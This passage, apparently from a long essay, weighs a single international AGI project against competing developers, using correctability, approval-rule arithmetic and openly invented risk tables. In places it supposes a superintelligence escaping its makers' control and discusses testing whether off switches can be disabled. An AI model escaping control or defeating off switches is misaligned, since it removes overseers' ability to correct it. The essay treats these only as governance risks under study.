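Supporters of a single project can reply that the American companies are not very independent either. They operate under one president, whose officials held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The Constitution requires him to leave office in January 2029, but no similar rule applies to a company's chief executive, and foreign governments can't remove either one.

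Company boards are also poor guardians of political power. Forethought argues that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for that purpose. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the directors, make a deal with them and the biggest shareholders, or stop answering to them. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought also expects that a government would step in before a private company got that far, creating a government project in a hurry and without allies. On this view, people who reject an international project because it concentrates power may end up with a national one that has no foreign votes, switches or expiry date.

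Whether several companies are safer than one project depends partly on how many of them a would-be dictator needs. Suppose each developer has an independent 20 percent chance of cooperating with a president who wants to stay in office illegally. With one project, he has a 20 percent chance of getting the help he needs. With five companies, his chance rises to about 67 percent if any one of them is enough, because its AI could overcome the others. If he needs all five, because any company that refused could expose him or help his opponents resist, his chance is 0.03 percent.

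These two cases probably describe different times. While the companies' models are close in ability, a president who won over one company would still face four others with AI nearly as good. If one company pulled far ahead, the others' refusal would matter much less, and the president would have had five companies, any of which might have become a leader willing to cooperate. Treating the chances as independent is also too favorable to the companies, because a president can pressure all of them at once through contracts, export controls and investigations.

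An international project has one advantage over a national project or private companies, because foreign governments would have rights inside it. A US president can't dismiss the Dutch prime minister or threaten her with prosecution, as he could threaten an American executive. Her few votes would not outweigh his 52 percent, but she could refuse to decrypt the weights, turn off the data centers or publish what her inspectors had found. She would have to act while the project still needed her country's cooperation.

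## Whether correctability can decide between them

If a Dutch prime minister shut down an international project's data centers, she would say that she was correcting a mistake, and the US president would probably say that the shutdown was the mistake. Both could appeal to correctability, and most listeners would believe whichever of them they already trusted, which is a good reason to suspect that appealing to it can't settle anything.

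A government or company also loses nothing by promising to keep mistakes fixable, because nobody argues for mistakes that can't be fixed. Nobody has measured how correctable any arrangement is, so each side can supply the estimate that suits it. Suppose a supporter of competing developers becomes convinced that superintelligence will probably escape its makers' control. He may now call a single project more correctable because loss of control has become his greatest fear, though he has learned nothing about how either arrangement corrects mistakes.

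Written principles don't necessarily help decide between one project and many. In an online forum comment, charbel raphael suggests some that any organization building superintelligence should sign, including preserving options, distributing power and maintaining reversibility. The director of a single project and the heads of ten rival companies could all sign them. The principles can also conflict, since a company that published its model weights would distribute power irreversibly.

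### Improvement without a destination

The futurist Kevin Kelly tries to judge progress without requiring people to agree on where it should lead. In 2011 he coined the word "protopia" for a future that gets perhaps 1 or 2 percent better each year and is "more a direction than a destination". People solve a problem, the solution creates new problems, and they solve those, gaining a few more choices each time. At 1 percent a year the world would be 2.7 times as well off after a century, and at 2 percent more than seven times. Kelly rejects utopia partly because one person's ideal society can be a prison for someone else. Protopia doesn't require a shared ideal, so people who disagree about almost everything could still pursue it.

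Kelly adds that the gains compound only if no catastrophe interrupts them, but he doesn't explain how much risk people should accept for faster gains. Suppose one path improves the world by 1 percent a year with no risk, and another improves it by 2 percent a year with a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything. On average the two paths do almost equally well, because 1.02 × 0.99 is 1.0098. Over a century, though, the risky path has a 63 percent chance of losing everything. Someone who wants only steady improvement has no way to choose between the two paths.

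In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill makes a similar objection to protopia, which he equates with Popper's piecemeal reform. He expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and people who take the most urgent one first won't know whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down, to gain wisdom and security. They may also choose quick benefits at the expense of the long term. Trial and error also takes time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill imagines the last century's technological and political changes packed into ten years, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

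MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, lost hikers who don't know where they should end up can still climb to higher ground and look around. Provisionally, he suggests that a viatopia might include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and good ways of making decisions together. It might also keep many possible futures open and make the structures that do all this hard to overturn.

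His last two items conflict, because a structure that nobody can easily overturn closes off some futures. Germany's constitution suggests a way to reconcile them. It forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, but leaves taxes, schools and most other matters to whoever wins the next election. A society could similarly protect its means of correcting mistakes and keep everything else open. But people would still have to decide what counts as a means of correction. Supporters of a single project would want to entrench the treaty that stops outsiders from training dangerous models, while supporters of many projects would choose a rule against merging the developers.

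MacAskill answers his own question about speed in *Better Futures* (2025), where he wants to slow the intelligence explosion as one way to keep options open. Under the same heading, he also wants to prevent autocracy after AGI. Yet two of his suggested ways of slowing down are to give one country or coalition a large lead and to have a single multilateral project, and he warns that both carry a strong risk of creating one extremely powerful entity. Both sides of the dispute can therefore appeal to "keeping our options open". He thinks the most promising versions are a leading country that spreads power among several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, and a fully global project. He told Wiblin in February 2026 that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor. That may be right, but he based it on a judgment about how governments behave, and he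 could not have reached it from the value of open options alone.

MacAskill would also have new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, an idea he traces to Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. An expiry date makes good institutions easier to replace as well as bad ones, and MacAskill notes that countries might spend huge resources competing for influence when the date comes.

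### How approval rules trade one error for another

Asking how many people must agree before a new AI system goes ahead clarifies part of the dispute. Suppose independent judges examine each proposed system, and each judge is wrong about one in five safe systems and one in five dangerous ones.

| Rule | Chance a dangerous system goes ahead | Chance a safe system is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 20% | 20% |
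| Two judges, both must approve | 4% | 36% |
| Two judges, either may approve | 36% | 4% |
| Five judges, all must approve | 0.03% | 67% |
| Five judges, any one may approve | 67% | 0.03% |
| Five judges, a majority must approve | 6% | 6% |

If two judges must both approve a system, a dangerous one passes only if both are wrong, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. A safe one passes only if both are right, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, so they block it 36 percent of the time. If one approval is enough, a dangerous system passes 36 percent of the time and a safe one is blocked 4 percent of the time.

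*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares economies organized as hierarchies, where few people have the authority to start a project, with polyarchies, where several people can each start one independently. A hierarchy rejects more good projects, and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones. Competing AI developers form something like a polyarchy, because one company may release a system that another thinks is too dangerous. But the number of developers doesn't determine how many approvals a launch needs. Competing companies would need approval from all three regulators if regulators in three countries each had a veto, and a single project would need only one approval if any of its division heads could launch a model.

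Which rule is better depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed systems are dangerous. If both judges must approve a system, 4 dangerous systems go ahead and the judges block 324 safe ones. If either judge can approve it, 36 dangerous systems go ahead and the judges block 36 safe ones. The stricter rule stops 32 more dangerous systems and 288 more safe ones, so it is better if releasing a dangerous system does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, releasing one would have to do more than 99 times as much harm.

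Collingridge's advice to prefer errors that people can reverse favors the stricter rule. A developer whose safe system is refused can submit it again next year, while nobody may be able to undo the release of a dangerous one. But resubmission helps dangerous systems too. If the two judges looked at each submission afresh, a dangerous system would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through within ten attempts. Judges who remember why they refused a system would be less likely to approve a dangerous one after repeated attempts, but they would also be slower to correct a mistaken refusal.

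*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees and worked out how much agreement a committee should require, given the cost of more evaluation. A five-member committee that decides by majority does well in the table because it guards against both errors, provided its members judge independently.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that good motives don't remove the problem of too many independent builders. Suppose a project would do harm of 1 on some scale. Everyone able to start it wants what is best for the world, but each misjudges its value by a random amount, usually no more than 1 either way. One such person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with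 ten it is 82 percent. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic person favors it, whatever the others think. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a couple of dozen rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but he was the one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

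Vetoes cause the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides for everybody. If nine governments each had to agree before an international project could resume after a pause, the project might stay paused long after it was safe to restart. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a treaty everyone must ratify can fail in the same way.

One remedy they suggest is for people who know how many others could act to demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, two people should each act only if they estimate the benefit at 0.54 or more on the same scale, and four people only at 1 or more. So developers should become more cautious as their number grows, but a race gives them a reason to become less cautious. Another remedy is a majority vote, which works almost as well in their model as knowing the truth, but somebody has to decide who votes. If only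 those able to go ahead may vote, the electorate leaves out people who thought the work too dangerous and so never learned to do it. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this fault, since it would exclude anyone who refused on principle to build such systems.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds other examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Its author thinks people already feel enough pressure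 to conform. Readers replied that new technology more often has global effects that nobody can undo.

The two sides are partly talking about different acts. Ellsberg published information so that others could judge a policy, and Petrov helped stop a possible disaster from starting. Neither released something that could spread by itself. A sensible rule for AI could therefore protect anyone who raises an alarm, while requiring several people to agree before a dangerous system goes ahead. One reader summarized this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Such a rule would suit either a single project or several companies.

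### A comparison with invented numbers

Approval rules cover one decision at a time. To compare whole arrangements, we also need to know how often each kind of mistake occurs and how often people correct it. All the figures below are invented. They reflect the assumptions that competing developers cause more technical disasters, because there are more developers and they hurry, and that a single project leads to more abuse of power, with less chance of undoing it.

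| | One project | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a technical disaster | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those corrected in time | 80% | 60% |
| Uncorrected technical disaster | 2% | 12% |
| Chance of serious abuse of power | 10% | 3% |
| Share of those corrected in time | 30% | 70% |
| Uncorrected abuse of power | 7% | 0.9% |
| **Total uncorrected** | **9%** | **12.9%** |

Adding the two kinds of failure slightly overstates the totals, because both could happen, but that hardly matters here.

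On these numbers the single project is safer, even though it is worse at correcting mistakes. Under a single project, the combined chance of a mistake is 20 percent, and people correct 11 points of that, or 55 percent, which leaves 9 points uncorrected. With many developers, the combined chance is 33 percent, and people correct 20.1 points, or 61 percent, which leaves 12.9 points. Someone who took correctability literally, as the chance that people correct a given mistake, would choose the arrangement with a higher chance of an uncorrected disaster. Both sides should therefore care about how many mistakes go uncorrected, which also depends on how many mistakes people make.

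Changing that number alone can reverse the result. Suppose technical disasters were only a third as likely under both arrangements, as someone who expects AI to be fairly easy to control might think. With the same correction rates, the total would fall to about 7.7 percent for one project and 4.9 percent for many developers. So people who fear the technology and people who fear its controllers can agree about how well each arrangement corrects mistakes and still choose differently.

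The comparison depends most on the assumption that many developers would correct 60 percent of their technical disasters. If they corrected 73 percent, 8.1 percentage points would remain, and adding 0.9 for abuse of power would bring their total to 9 percent, the same as the single project's. If they corrected 85 percent, their total would be 5.4 percent.

People correct a technical mistake only if they notice it, admit it and stop it. If competing developers notice 90 percent of dangerous flaws, admit 90 percent of those and can stop 74 percent of what they admit, they correct about 60 percent overall, the figure in the table. A common limit that let them stop 90 percent of the flaws they admit would raise the overall figure to 73 percent, enough to match the single project. Even if they could stop every flaw they admitted, they would correct only 81 percent, because some flaws would still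 go unnoticed or unadmitted. That would bring the total down to 6.6 percent. To reach 85 percent, the companies would also need better detection or more honesty.

A common limit also creates a regulator who might abuse his power. If the companies reached 85 percent, technical disasters would account for 4.5 points, so abuse could add another 4.5 before their total matched the single project's. Suppose people could correct the regulator's abuses only 30 percent of the time, the same rate as for a single project's. On these assumptions, the chance of abuse could more than double, from 3 percent to about 6.4 percent, before the limit stopped being worthwhile.

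Supporters of a single project can improve their figures too. If allied governments' votes, off switches and expiry dates let people correct 66 percent of abuses instead of 30 percent, the single project's total would also be 5.4 percent. But a monopoly would then have to be almost as easy to correct as a field of rivals, for which the table uses 70 percent. That would be hard to achieve, because the project could weaken these safeguards as its AI improved.

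The estimates for a single project may also change more over time. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when few people have the power to appoint them. A single AI project might have an excellent director for five years and a terrible one for the next five, so its record under the first would be a poor guide to its performance under the second.

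### Three verdicts on the standard

Correctability is a meaningful standard even though both sides can claim it. The prosecution and the defense both claim to want a fair trial, and we can still tell that a trial was unfair if the judge took a bribe. A standard has content if it commits people to conclusions they would rather avoid, and correctability does. Supporters of open weights have to accept that nobody can recall a published model, and supporters of MacAskill's international project have to accept that the United States could outvote everyone else on most decisions. Critics are right to call correctability empty when someone promises it without explaining who would notice a mistake, who could stop it, and what would keep those people from losing their power to do so.

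The opposite view is that correctability decides the matter, most plausibly in favor of competing developers. A government can merge several companies later, but it may never be able to break up a single project that controls the most capable AI. The United States sued to break up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and did not complete the breakup until 1984, and a project with superintelligence could use it to resist. On this view, people should keep several developers for now because they can still reverse that choice.

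This argument is good while AI improves gradually, but the chance to merge the companies on good terms could disappear if one of them pulled far ahead within a few months. And if one of five companies lost control of a superintelligence, there might be no government left to merge the others. A supporter of a single project can therefore claim that extinction is the most permanent mistake, and that a single project preserves the options that matter. Both sides are trying to avoid an irreversible outcome, but irreversibility doesn't show how likely an outcome is.

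Correctability rules out some options and turns much of the remaining disagreement into questions of fact. It rules out an option when another version of the same arrangement has better safeguards. A national project built to win a race is harder to correct than the same project with outside testers, protection for staff who object and a board that can halt training. If those safeguards cause only a short delay, someone who cares about correctability has no good reason to refuse them. Competing companies with no way to stop together are also harder to correct than the same companies under an enforceable limit. Correctability also counts against a permanent ban on advanced AI that no majority could lift, because researchers might later find a safe way to build it.

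Correctability is less decisive when the safeguard has serious drawbacks. A government that expects China to overtake it within weeks may think that outside testers would leak secrets or cause fatal delays. Supporters of open weights may accept a few months of testing before publication but refuse a permanent ban because it would leave a few companies in control of the strongest AI. Both can hold these views without rejecting correctability. Their objections depend on judgments about how large a lead is, how fast defenders can use a new model, or how likely a company is to abuse its position, and evidence could change those judgments.

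The invented table shows which evidence would help most. If governments tested a common limit and found that companies obeyed it for six months, the 60 percent should rise. Evidence that companies had hidden large training runs would be a reason to lower it. If engineers repeatedly tried and failed to disable an off switch, that would be a reason to raise the single project's 30 percent, though trials with today's AI might be weak evidence about a much more capable system. These tests won't produce exact figures, but the two sides could agree in advance which results would count against each of them.

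### Choices that depend on other values

Even people who agreed on every number would have to decide whose mistakes count and who decides that something is a mistake. After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote. Federal troops stopped protecting them in 1877, and Southern states then took the vote from most Black citizens, largely until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The politicians who began this called themselves Redeemers, as if they were correcting a mistake. Making policies easier to reverse also makes good policies easier to reverse, and people need some view of justice to tell good policies from bad ones. With a single Western AI project, people in India or Nigeria might regard the project itself as the mistake and have no vote on whether to continue it. Popper's test is whether people can remove their rulers, and applying it requires deciding which people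 must have that power.

The totals above count permanent tyranny and extinction as equally bad. But most of the single project's risk is abuse of power, while most of the competing developers' risk is technical disaster. If every uncorrected abuse leads to permanent tyranny and every uncorrected technical disaster leads to extinction, whether one project is better depends on how much worse extinction is than permanent tyranny.

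| Technical disasters that many developers correct | Their total uncorrected risk | One project is better if extinction is worse than tyranny by a factor above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.9% | 0.6 |
| 73% | 9% | 1 |
| 85% | 5.4% | 2.4 |

In the middle row, people should prefer one project if they think extinction is worse than permanent tyranny, and many developers if they think tyranny is worse. In the last row, many developers have the lower total, but that wouldn't persuade someone who thought extinction three times as bad as tyranny.

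MacAskill measures futures as a percentage of the best one people could feasibly reach, which gives one way to estimate the factor. Suppose a free society would reach 10 percent, a permanent tyranny 2 percent, and extinction 0 percent. Extinction then loses 10 points and tyranny 8, so extinction is 1.25 times as bad. If a free society would eventually reach 100 percent, the losses are 100 and 98, so people with high hopes for a free society should fear permanent tyranny nearly as much as extinction. Those who mainly care about the eight billion people alive today may think extinction far worse, because most people under a tyranny would still want to go on living. A tyranny that tortured people on a vast scale could be worse than extinction.

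Delay also causes some harm that can't be undone, since lifting a pause won't bring back people who died waiting for a cure. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths, about 0.075 percent of the world's population. Someone who counts only people alive now, and counts each life equally, should then accept a year's delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.4 points. People who also count future generations would accept much longer delays for the same reduction in risk. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably want a shorter delay without being mistaken about the facts.
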